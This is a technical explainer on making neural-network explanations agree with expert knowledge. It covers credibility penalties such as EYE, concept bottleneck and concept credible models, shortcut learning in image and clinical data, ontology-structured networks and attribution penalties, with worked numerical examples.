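# Making neural network explanations agree with prior knowledge: credibility penalties and ontology-shaped networks

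## What it means to constrain an explanation with prior knowledge

A machine-learning model predicts an outcome from measurements, using numerical settings that a computer has fitted to past cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will fall ill, and biologists use them to tell tumours from healthy tissue by the activity of thousands of genes. People in both fields also want an explanation, meaning an account of which measurements a prediction depends on. A model can predict well even when its explanation contradicts what specialists know. Constraining the explanation with prior knowledge means building some of that knowledge into the model, or into the procedure that fits it, so that the predictions have a basis that specialists recognise.

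### Weights, hidden units and penalties

A linear model is the easiest to explain. It multiplies each input, or feature, by a number (the feature's weight) and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are features such as age or blood pressure, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. A positive weight means that a higher value of the feature raises the predicted risk, and a feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the prediction. Logistic regression, a standard tool in medicine, converts the score into a probability. Doctors can look at the weights to see why the model rates a patient as high-risk.

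A neural network chains many such sums together. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* that each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden units. In an ordinary network, nobody decides what a hidden unit stands for, so the weights no longer work as an explanation. Researchers instead compute attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. One common method measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* that an attribution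 shows that a feature mattered to the model, but not why.

Fitting, or training, works by trial and correction. The computer compares the model's predictions with the known outcomes, sums up the errors in one number, the training loss, and adjusts the weights step by step to bring that number down. Most practitioners add a second term:

quantity to minimise = training loss + λ × penalty

The penalty, or regulariser, raises the training objective more for some solutions than for others, and λ sets how strongly. Two standard penalties, ridge and lasso, use no knowledge of the subject matter. Ridge adds up the squares of the weights and tends to spread weight over many features, while lasso adds up their absolute values and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Such penalties are nearly indispensable in genomics, where a study usually has far more measurements than patients and an unpenalised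 network would fit random noise in its sample.

### Why the data leave the explanation open

Suppose a clinic wants to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes. It could use body mass index or waist circumference, but people with a high body mass index mostly have large waists too. *Development and validation of a model for predicting incident type 2 diabetes* reports a correlation of 0.74 between the two measures, where 1 would be perfect. A model that used waist circumference reached an AUC of 0.791, and one that used body mass index instead reached 0.789. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who later falls ill above a random person who does not; guessing gives 0.5.) *Anthropometric predictors of incident type 2 diabetes mellitus in Iranian women* also found the two measures equal as predictors, with a correlation of 0.83. One clinic could therefore report that the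 risk depends on body mass index and another that it depends on the waist, and these accuracy figures would give no reason to prefer either explanation. The choice matters when somebody uses the model to explain what drives the disease, or applies it to muscular people, who can be heavy but have narrow waists.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) credits the name to Breiman and defines the effect as many datasets having many models that are about equally good. *Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) considers the extreme case of two perfectly correlated features, where the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½ then give identical predictions. Ridge regression selects ½ and ½ because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is ½ for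 that pair and 1 for the other two. Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for all three pairs, so it doesn't favor any of them. Ridge therefore determines the explanation through a penalty that wasn't chosen for medical reasons, while lasso leaves it to chance.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) measured how far this goes in real data. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to separate tumour from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 strengths of the ridge penalty on each of 100 divisions of the patients into training and test groups. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by 0.21 percentage points, but the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 divisions under a strong penalty and in none under a weak one. The gene CCK was among them in 2 divisions under a strong penalty and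 87 under a weak one. A ridge-penalised regression has a single best solution for given data and a given penalty strength, so within each division the strength alone produced the change. Many genomics groups average explanations over a range of strengths, but HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that did so. The disagreement was reproducible for individual genes but not for pathways, the groups of genes that work together, so it remains open whether an explanation in coarser terms would be steadier.

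*Equally Good, Yet Different*, a 2026 benchmark study, treats the same freedom as a risk of abuse. It uses the term "explanation hackability" for an analyst's ability to choose, among near-optimal models, the one whose important features suit a preferred story. The freedom can also be useful. If several explanations fit the data about equally well, choosing the one that agrees with medical knowledge sacrifices little or no accuracy. A constraint makes this choice during training. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), doctors make it after training, picking from many equally good intensive-care scores that an algorithm produces.

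### Readable, faithful, or in agreement with experts

People praise explanations for different reasons. An explanation is readable if a person can follow it, faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction, and in agreement with experts if they already accept the grounds it gives. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Agreement with experts is a kind of plausibility that can be checked against established knowledge.

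*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a case from the 1990s that shows why the distinction matters. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A rule-learning model produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was readable and faithful to the model but medically backwards. It was also a shortcut, a signal that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails once conditions change, as they would if a hospital sent asthmatics home on the model's advice. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers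 could change its asthma weight by hand. They rejected the neural network, although it was the most accurate model, because they could not tell what else it had learned.

Each property can also occur alone. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model by highlighting random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Anybody can read the highlights, and users would even make better decisions with them, but they reflect neither the model's computation nor any knowledge of the subject. A printout of every weight in the pneumonia network would be faithful because it would contain the whole computation. But no doctor could read it, and Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, which conflicts with medical knowledge. An explanation that only agrees with prior knowledge is a more contrived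 case. It could score several thousand hospital variables, too many to take in, and give recognised risk factors high scores only because somebody trained the attributions to do so, while the predictions depend on something else.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing in which a coloured square, the background or an overall tint also predicted the label. Penalties on the attributions improved their match with the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. On test pictures where the added cue no longer predicted the label, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Attributions that matched the garment better were not reliably more faithful to the model.

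Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model can be false about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) illustrates this with two models that behave the same way, though only one works internally as the phenomenon does. A scientist with a faithful description of either model would have the same evidence for it, but only one description is true of nature. Prior knowledge can be a reason to prefer one such model over the other. But when a constraint makes an explanation agree with prior knowledge, that agreement is poor evidence that the experts were right.

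Wang and colleagues summarize the problem as "interpretability does not imply credibility". They call a model credible if its reasons agree at least partly with established knowledge and it predicts about as well as competing models. The performance condition is there so that the model follows experts only where the data support them.

### A list of features and an ontology

Expert knowledge can be a simple list. To predict which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a dangerous gut infection, Wang and colleagues worked with infectious-disease specialists and marked 264 of 4,739 recorded variables as known risk factors. The list doesn't show how strongly or in which direction each factor affects risk, or how the factors are related.

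An ontology is a structured vocabulary of a field, with defined links between its terms. Biologists' main one is the Gene Ontology, which covers what genes do. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July 2025 release had 39,906 terms. Of these, 25,699 name biological processes such as DNA replication, 10,155 name molecular functions (what a single gene product does) and 4,052 name places in the cell.

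A small piece is about making sugars. A monosaccharide is a simple sugar, a hexose is a monosaccharide with six carbon atoms, and gluconeogenesis is the making of new glucose, a hexose.

| Term | Link | Broader term |
|---|---|---|
| gluconeogenesis | is a | hexose biosynthetic process |
| hexose biosynthetic process | is a | hexose metabolic process |
| hexose biosynthetic process | is a | monosaccharide biosynthetic process |

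The lower two links come from the Gene Ontology's overview. The link from gluconeogenesis comes from Planteome, a plant-biology resource that lists the same terms. Hexose biosynthesis has two parents because making a substance is a kind of metabolism and a hexose is a kind of monosaccharide. A tree that allowed each term only one parent could not represent both relationships.

Annotations connect genes to the ontology. Each one states that a gene's product has the function, location or role that a term names. A gene annotated to gluconeogenesis also belongs under all the broader terms in the table. According to the Gene Ontology's guide to relations, genes can safely inherit broader terms through "is a" links and "part of" links, such as the one from the inner mitochondrial membrane to the mitochondrion. They can't safely do so through "regulates" links, because a gene that regulates the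 breakdown of glucose need not take part in it. The basic edition of the ontology contains no loops, as Alliance of Genome Resources' *Relations* notes, so annotations can always pass upwards to broader terms. A network that passes signals in one direction, from genes to specific terms to general ones, must also have no loops.

The ontology is unfinished, and any model built on it will have the same gaps. Over about three years, its editors added 768 terms and retired 4,173, some because they were redundant and others because they described experimental results rather than normal biology. Aleksander and colleagues report that 84% of human protein-coding genes have reviewed annotations, but only 47% have them for all three of process, function and location.

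### Where the knowledge acts, and how strictly

Knowledge can act on a model's weights. The EYE penalty of Wang and colleagues, for instance, makes weight on an unlabelled feature cost more than weight on one that experts have labelled. In a deep network, where single weights mean little, the penalty can act on the attributions instead. Dembinsky and colleagues give the general recipe:

quantity to minimise = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

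The explanation loss measures the mismatch between the model's attributions and the inputs that people have marked as relevant. A designer can also build knowledge into the network's structure by letting each hidden unit stand for an ontology term and using a mask, a matrix of zeros and ones, to keep only the connections that the ontology contains. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) sorts the field slightly differently, by whether knowledge changes the input data, the loss function or the network itself. Penalties on weights and on attributions both fall under the loss function in that scheme.

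A soft constraint is a penalty that expresses a preference, which the data can override if following it would reduce accuracy too much. A hard constraint is built into the model, and no amount of data can override it. Wang and colleagues tried the same 264 risk factors both ways. Using the list as a penalty gave an AUC of 0.753, close to the 0.760 of a lasso model that did not use the list and ranked far fewer of the known factors near the top. Restricting the model to the listed features lowered the AUC to 0.598, so much of what predicts the infection evidently lay outside the list. For deaths in intensive care, where the list held 16 of 130 features, the gap was narrower, with an AUC of 0.815 for the penalty and 0.754 for the restricted model. The accuracy lost to a hard constraint therefore depends on how much predictive information the experts left out.

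The form of the knowledge and the strictness of the constraint are separate choices, so a list doesn't have to be paired with a penalty, or an ontology with fixed wiring.

| | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| List of features | Reliance on unlabelled features adds to the loss | The model receives only the labelled features |
| Ontology | Departures from the ontology add to the loss | Connections missing from the ontology cannot form |

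The survey by Beckh and colleagues includes ontologies used both to structure networks and to define penalties. In one biological model, the neurons represent genes and Gene Ontology terms, and the connections follow the known links between them. Several medical applications instead based penalties on ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and on the clinical vocabulary SNOMED.

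## Penalties on learned concepts, and when they keep a shortcut

The EYE penalty, which favours expert-labelled features, suits inputs that a doctor can recognise, such as age or blood pressure. An X-ray's inputs are pixels, and nobody can say whether the brightness of one pixel is a risk factor. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the penalty to the last layer of a deep network instead of to its inputs. That layer is usually a linear model whose inputs are the numbers computed by earlier layers. If some of those numbers represent things that experts know to matter, the penalty can favour them as it would favour labelled features in patient records.

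The penalty's purpose changed along with its location. The 2018 paper on credible models used EYE to get explanations that doctors would accept. The 2022 paper uses it to stop a model from depending on a shortcut, and so tests whether the model stays accurate when the shortcut no longer works.

### Known concepts, unknown concepts and the shortcut

Suppose a hospital trains a network to grade knee arthritis from X-rays, and its staff tend to use a mobile scanner for patients who can barely walk. The scanner leaves traces in the image, so the network can grade the knee partly by recognising the scanner type. The scanner type is the shortcut, S. The known concepts, C, are the signs that radiologists already look for, such as bone spurs. The unknown concepts, U, are other signs in the image that are relevant to the disease but that nobody has listed. Y is the outcome, and X is the whole image,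 which contains C, U and the traces of S.

Ignoring U would waste information. Wang and colleagues report that doctors correctly diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure only about 70% of the time, and that machine-learning models have improved on that and kept working in other hospitals. One of these models had learned that a "saber sheath" trachea, a windpipe narrowed from side to side, points to a flare-up of chronic obstructive lung disease. Most clinicians asked to list the relevant signs would mention over-inflated lungs but not the windpipe.

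Many remedies for shortcuts require someone to identify the shortcut beforehand. The method of Wang and colleagues doesn't, but it needs a version of C that is free of S. They obtain this either from a network trained to recognise labelled concepts or from one trained on a related medical task in which the same shortcut is unlikely to help.

### From a bottleneck to a credible model

The simplest way to use C is to allow the model nothing else. A concept bottleneck model, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines it, has two parts. The part g turns the image into concept values, and the part f turns those values into a prediction:

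prediction = f(g(x))

The designer can train f on the concept values that g produces, or train both parts together. Joint training lets g adjust its version of the concepts to help the prediction, but a concept's value may then encode more than its name suggests. The 2020 experiments found bottlenecks about as accurate as ordinary networks, though this depends on how complete the concepts are. Because a bottleneck is a hard constraint, the prediction loses whatever U could add.

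Wang and colleagues propose two concept credible models (CCMs) that let U contribute to the prediction again. CCM RES trains a bottleneck, then trains a second network on the residual, the part of the outcome that the bottleneck failed to predict. The final prediction is the sum of their outputs. If C predicts the outcome well, the second network has little residual to learn from.

CCM EYE combines the two sources in one linear layer:

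prediction = θc · fc(x) + θx · fx(x)

Here fc(x) holds the known concepts, and fx(x) holds the last-layer numbers of an ordinary network, which can contain both U and S. The θ's are weights. Training minimises the usual loss plus λJ, where

J = ‖θx‖₁ + √(‖θx‖₁² + ‖θc‖₂²)

‖θx‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights on the ordinary network's numbers, and ‖θc‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights on the known concepts. A single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1 if it is on a known concept and 2 if it is on anything else.

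Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing λ is to take the largest value at which accuracy on held-out data is not statistically worse than an ordinary network's, judged by a 95% confidence interval. The model therefore relies on C as much as it can without a detectable loss of accuracy. However, the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data, so the rule cannot detect losses that appear only when the shortcut fails.

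### Two assumptions and a consistency argument

The method assumes invariance and redundancy. Invariance means that S has no effect on C. If a technician imaged the same knee on a different scanner, the bone spurs would still be there. Without invariance, even a model that used only C would depend indirectly on the scanner. Redundancy means that S adds nothing to the prediction once C is known. Given the bone spurs and the other known signs, knowing the type of scanner doesn't help grade the arthritis. Without redundancy, S improves accuracy on the training data, so a method that protects accuracy may keep it. Checking either assumption requires knowing what S is.

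Wang and colleagues write that they assume nothing about how S and U are correlated, but this claim is too strong in the linear case. If Y = aC + bU plus random error, and b is not zero, redundancy requires that S carry no information about U beyond what C carries, so S and U can be correlated only through C.

Their consistency argument shows that, with unlimited data, a linear CCM EYE recovers the true weights even in what they regard as the worst case, where C and S are perfectly correlated in training. After standardising, which rescales each variable to mean 0 and variance 1, S equals C or −C. For example, if Y = 2C + U and S = C, weights of 2 on C and 0 on S fit perfectly, but so do weights of 1 on each. Ridge regression chooses the even split, which gives wrong predictions when C and S differ. The EYE penalty J is 3.24 for the true weights, 3.62 if half a unit of weight moves from C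 to S, and 4.24 if a whole unit moves, so EYE puts no weight on S. U keeps its weight because no combination of C and S can replace it. With unlimited data, the confidence interval also shrinks to zero width, so the rule for λ allows no loss of accuracy and the penalty only affects the choice between equally good fits.

CCM RES needs the stronger condition that U is independent of S. Its bottleneck then learns 2C, and the residual is U, which S cannot help to predict. If U is correlated with C, the bottleneck's coefficient on C includes some of U's effect, which the second network has to subtract. It can do so using S, which is a copy of C, so the shortcut enters the model.

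Both proofs concern linear models in which C, U and S are separate columns. Wang and colleagues call the proofs a sanity check for deep networks, where the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### Bird photographs with grain as the shortcut

Their main experiment uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as beak colour. They added random grain to the pictures at one of ten strengths, depending on the species, as if photographers could get only poor shots of some birds. They set the strength according to the species predicted by a concept-based model trained on clean pictures. The grain therefore carried information about the species only through C, which satisfied redundancy. To satisfy invariance, they trained the network that supplies C on pictures whose grain was unrelated to the species.

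| Model | Accuracy with species-dependent grain | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Standard network plus C, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The standard network lost 20 points when the grain disappeared, so it had been using the grain. The bottleneck lost nothing but started about four points lower. The third row shows CCM EYE with λ set to zero, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of having C at all. Access to C raised clean accuracy by 13.9 points over the standard network, and the penalty added another 5.5.

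CCM EYE's lead over the bottleneck on clean pictures is smaller, at 2.4 points. The confidence intervals, 74.1 to 76.5% and 71.7 to 73.9%, do not overlap, but they come from resampling the test pictures and would not capture variation between training runs.

The usual heat maps of important pixels would not have revealed this shortcut. Wang and colleagues drew them for all the models, and every map highlighted the bird, even the one for the standard network, which depended on the grain. Grain covers the whole picture, so there is no particular region to highlight.

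They then deliberately broke the assumptions. To violate invariance, they trained the concept network on pictures in which grain depended on the species with some probability, and raised that probability in steps. Both credible models continued to perform better on clean pictures until the probability reached 1, so even a fairly contaminated C was better than none.

To violate redundancy, they replaced columns of C with random numbers while the grain still reflected the original concepts. The replaced concepts were now effectively unknown, and the grain carried information about them. With 100 columns replaced, a linear model given C and S clearly beat one given C alone. The credible models still did best on clean pictures until every column was random, when they matched the standard network. This also suggests that experts can be wrong about many concepts without doing much harm, as long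 as some good ones remain on the list.

In a harsher version, the grain depended directly on the true species, so it contained information found in neither C nor U. CCM RES then did worse than the standard network on the grainy pictures and on some of the clean tests. CCM EYE still did better than the standard network on clean pictures, but the unpenalised model with access to C did about as well as CCM EYE except when the species completely determined the grain.

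### Patient sex in chest X-rays

A more realistic test used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital dataset. The task was to detect oedema, excess fluid in the lungs. Wang and colleagues made sex a shortcut by dropping women with oedema and men without it from the training data until the correlation between being male and having oedema was 0.65. For C they used the last layer of a network they trained to recognise an enlarged heart, because heart disease can lead to fluid in the lungs.

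This C consists of 2,048 unnamed numbers. Experts chose the task it came from, but no expert has inspected the concepts. Sex had a correlation of only −0.025 with an enlarged heart, so it was of little use to the network. The 2,048 numbers may still encode sex, though. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) addresses such surplus information by penalizing how much the concept layer retains about the input, while preserving what helps the task. The penalty improved six families of bottleneck model on three benchmarks. But a shortcut helps the task in the training data, so such a penalty would not obviously remove it.

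The researchers tested the oedema models on groups of patients in which the correlation between sex and oedema ranged from 1 to −1, a complete reversal. Every model did worse as the correlation turned negative. CCM EYE beat the bottleneck when the test patients resembled those in training, and its lead over the other models was largest when the correlation had reversed. In further runs with training correlations of 0.7 and above, it fell behind the bottleneck when the test patients differed greatly from those in training. Redundancy fails in this experiment because sex carries information about oedema that C does not, so preserving accuracy on the biased data requires some dependence on sex.

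The bottleneck had a similar advantage in a test on deaths in intensive care. Of the 130 features, C contained age and the 15 variables of a standard severity score. Wang and colleagues treated any other feature that was strongly correlated with C as a shortcut and set it to zero at test time. CCM EYE performed best when the shortcuts were highly correlated with C, and second to the bottleneck when the definition included weaker correlations. CCM RES performed poorly throughout. With the cut-off for shortcuts at a correlation of 0.8, 57% of the features in U had a correlation of at least 0.1 with some shortcut, so they lacked the independence that CCM RES needs.

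### When the shortcut contains unknown causes

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, argue that penalties against shortcuts can over-regularise, meaning that they suppress genuine causes along with spurious ones. An important case for EYE is a shortcut that is a mixture of known and unknown causes:

S = δc C + δu U

The knee clinic could easily produce one. Staff might choose the mobile scanner partly because of signs in the patient's notes and partly because of an impression they never write down. If that impression reflects real disease, the scanner type contains information about U.

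An example with small numbers shows what EYE then does. Let C and U be independent and standardised, let Y = 2C + U, and let S = 0.71C + 0.71U, where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded. If S has weight s, the model still fits perfectly as long as C has weight 2 − 0.71s and U has weight 1 − 0.71s. For s between 0 and 1.41, the penalty is

J = (1 + 0.29s) + √((1 + 0.29s)² + (2 − 0.71s)²)

With the true weights, s is 0 and J is 3.24. J reaches its minimum of 3.12 at s = 1, where the weights are about 1.29 on C, 0.29 on U and 1.00 on S. Each unit of weight on S replaces 0.71 units on U, which is penalized at the same rate, and 0.71 units on C. The total weight outside C rises by only 0.29, and the smaller weight on C lowers J by more than this increase raises it.

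The next table compares this with other ways of choosing. The last column gives the mean squared error if S turns into random noise of the same variance after training. For scale, always predicting the average would give an error of 5.

| Method | Weight on C | Weight on U | Weight on S | Error once S is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| CCM RES, ridge in its second stage | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
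| Concept bottleneck | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| EYE | 1.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Ridge | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 2.25 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0 | 1.41 | 4.00 |

EYE barely does better than ridge here. The bottleneck was the only method with any error in training, but its error afterwards is half of EYE's. CCM RES does well because its first stage has already given C its full weight of 2, which leaves less to gain from a variable that contains C. With lasso in the second stage, CCM RES would recover the true weights exactly. Its good performance depends on C and U being independent, which they were not in the intensive-care data.

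Hong and colleagues state that standardising the variables makes δc + δu equal 1, but in the example the sum is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. If C and U are independent, the variance of S is δc² + δu², so the squares sum to 1. If C and U have correlation ρ, the condition becomes δc² + δu² + 2ρδcδu = 1. When both δ's are positive, δc + δu equals 1 only if ρ = 1.

The slip reverses the conclusion about EYE. If the δ's summed to 1, moving weight to S would add as much weight outside C as it removed from C, and the penalty would always rise. With δ's of 0.5 and 0.5, for instance, J rises from 3.24 at s = 0 to 3.62 at s = 1, so EYE leaves the shortcut out. With the correct scaling and positive coefficients, EYE gives weight to S whenever the ratio of U to C is higher in S than in the outcome. In the example, that ratio is 1 in the shortcut and ½ in the outcome. A shortcut made up mostly of known causes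 would get no weight.

The example does not contradict the 2022 proof, which requires C and S to be perfectly correlated; here their correlation is 0.71. The redundancy condition fails too, since C and S together determine U and therefore Y. Wang and colleagues remark that they cannot guarantee consistency if S is a function of U. They add that if S is not an exact linear combination of C and U, there is only one best fit, and even a standard model finds the right weights with unlimited data. In theory, a little independent randomness in S would therefore let every method except the bottleneck find the right weights. But with a few hundred patients and a λ above zero, the exchange that lowers J could still reduce accuracy too little for anyone to notice.

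Over-regularisation undermines two of the 2022 paper's practical claims. The first is that the rule for λ protects useful unknown concepts. In the example, the weight on U falls from 1 to 0.29 while the error on data with the shortcut stays at zero, so no check on such data could detect the problem. The second is that CCM EYE is preferable to CCM RES because EYE does not need U and S to be independent. EYE does not need full independence, but it does need S to add no information about U once C is known, and a hospital that has not identified S cannot check this.

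In a deep network, unlike in the linear example, EYE can choose between U and S only if they sit in different units of the last layer. An ordinary network trained on biased data may combine them, and if every unit carried U + S, no choice of weights could use one without the other. The penalty also depends on scale, because a network that could double a unit's output and halve its weight would make the same predictions with less penalty on that weight. CCM EYE's formula avoids this by adjusting only the final weights, but training the earlier layers under the same penalty would require a way to prevent it. In the bird experiment, CCM EYE was almost as accurate on clean pictures as on grainy ones, which suggests that U and the grain were separable enough in that network.

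### Measuring how much bypasses the concepts

Even if the penalty cannot guarantee that a model relies on C, we can measure how much it does. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) study models that, like both CCMs, send extra information around the concepts through a path called a sidechannel. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same after they replace the sidechannel's content with something unrelated to the input. A score of 100% means the sidechannel never changes a decision. With 1,000 test cases, the inequality they use gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, though they report 2 points.

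They also turn the idea into a penalty on the difference between predictions with and without the sidechannel. State-of-the-art models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the sidechannel, and the penalty substantially reduced this reliance. But the score does not distinguish U from S, so a model that uses the sidechannel to recognise a narrowed windpipe scores no better than one that uses it to recognise the scanner. A strong enough penalty turns either model into a bottleneck.

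Debot and Marra also show that a model may need its sidechannel even when the concepts are complete. Suppose the outcome occurs when exactly one of two signs is present. No weighted sum of the two signs can express that rule, so a model with a linear final layer needs the sidechannel to represent it. CCM EYE has a linear final layer, so any interaction between known concepts must pass through fx, where it is penalized as heavily as a shortcut. If someone knows that the interaction matters, the designer could avoid this by adding it to C as a separate concept.

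### Estimating causes instead of listing them

EYE divides features into those that experts have labelled and the rest. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, replace that division with a number. For each recorded attribute of an input, such as the race of a tweet's author, they estimate how much changing the attribute would change the true label. They then train the classifier with the penalty

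Σ (change in the prediction when the attribute changes − estimated causal effect)²

where the sum runs over the attributes. If race has no effect on whether a tweet is positive, the estimate should be near zero, and the penalty discourages the classifier from responding to race. An attribute with a genuine effect keeps it. The aim is to avoid the kind of error that a yes-or-no decision invites, where one misjudged attribute makes the model ignore a real cause.

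For a simplified linear version, Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated effects can be wrong as long as their order is right. The strength of the penalty on each attribute's weight is 1 divided by the size of the attribute's estimated effect, so the method works like an EYE penalty with graded penalty strengths. With one causal and one spurious attribute, the causal one only needs the larger estimate, but with several of each, it has to be larger by a certain factor.

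The estimates can be very wrong when a cause of the label is unmeasured. In an artificial text dataset, one attribute had no true effect on the label but was correlated with a hidden third factor that did. When the attribute and the hidden factor agreed in 99% of cases, two estimators gave effects of 0.70 and 0.67. When the third factor was observed, they gave 0.15 and 0.22. The EYE example has a similar problem, since the shortcut could serve as a proxy for the unmeasured U.

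Kumar and colleagues' method was still more accurate than the rival methods on the dataset with the hidden factor, averaged over cases where the misleading correlation held and cases where it did not. The theorem about order does not explain this success, because their experiments used the full penalty. That penalty pulls the classifier's response towards the estimate, so if the estimate for an irrelevant attribute is 0.70, it pulls the response towards 0.70. They also give no guarantee for data in which the label causes the input, as when a laboratory-confirmed disease causes the signs in a medical image. A radiologist's label, in contrast, depends on the image.

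### Removing a shortcut that experts can see

CCMs are meant for shortcuts that nobody has spotted. Some models list their concepts in readable form, so an expert who finds "beach" among the reasons for calling something a seabird can delete it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Six people marked the concepts they considered spurious. The table gives accuracy on the combination of bird type and background that each model classifies worst. PIP-Net represents its concepts as image patches, and Post-hoc CBM represents them as words.

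| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deleting the concepts helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this is because PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts and Post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30. A model that has few concepts and has relied on the background is left with few concepts to predict from. After concepts such as "beach" and "forest" were deleted, ordinary retraining let the model use the background again through "water" and "bamboo".

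CBDebug, the paper's own method, changes the training data instead of relying on deletion. It scores every training picture for the concepts the experts rejected. It then shuffles the bird labels so that they are unrelated to those concepts, and trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and labels from the shuffled ones. A picture that looks more like a shuffled pair, such as a waterbird on grass, gets a large weight in retraining. For pictures that fit the old pattern, CBDebug often mixes in an image of a rejected concept, such as bamboo behind a waterbird, and leaves the label unchanged.

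The gains are large but inconsistent. The 51.9% figure has a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions, and reweighting without the added images did slightly better there, at 55.6%. When a language model chose the concepts to reject, deletion alone reduced worst-group accuracy on Post-hoc CBM to 2.5%, while CBDebug reached 58.3%. Enouen and Galhotra warn that inaccurate feedback can cancel the gains. The method also works only if the shortcut appears among the concepts, as a beach does but the grain in the bird photographs might not.

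Several methods from 2026 make the correction without a full round of expert feedback and retraining. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically selects background concepts inside CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and switches them off. On Waterbirds this gave better accuracy than choosing the land-related concepts by hand. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model unchanged. A second model rewrites each input with a different value of the shortcut, and the method averages the predictions over the rewritten versions. The researchers prove that the best predictor unaffected by the shortcut is a weighted average of this kind. However, the right averaging weights depend on the training distribution, and in general nobody can recover them from the trained model and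 unlabelled test data alone. The method therefore needs further assumptions, and the researchers provide tests for them.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to the problem of over-regularisation. Its method needs no labels for the shortcut. It uses the weight changes from fine-tuning to find the relevant direction in the network's internal representation, then blocks the spurious correlation from forming along that direction. The concept stays in the network, so the model can still use any genuine information about the task it had learned there before fine-tuning.

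## Penalties on a deep network's attributions

A concept credible model needs a network that already recognises the known concepts. A hospital may have a simpler form of prior knowledge, such as X-rays on which a radiologist has outlined the lungs. Explanation-guided learning uses such annotations directly by penalising attributions that disagree with them.

### One training step

Suppose a model scores how harmless a skin lesion is from two inputs, x₁ for the lesion's appearance and x₂ for a coloured patch stuck beside it. An expert has marked the patch as irrelevant. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0.5. In one training case, both inputs are 1 and the correct score is 1.

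1. Predict. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The error is zero, so ordinary training would change nothing.
2. Attribute. The computer finds how fast the score changes with each input, which is 0.5 for the lesion and 0.5 for the patch.
3. Compare. Only the patch carries a mark, so the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25.
4. Update. The computer adjusts the weights to lower the squared error plus λ times the penalty. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, w₂ falls to 0.4 and w₁ stays at 0.5.

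On the next pass the score is 0.9, which is too low. The error now pushes both weights up while the penalty pushes w₂ down, so w₁ rises to 0.52 and w₂ falls to 0.34. After many passes w₁ approaches 1 and w₂ approaches 0, and the model predicts as well as before using only the lesion.

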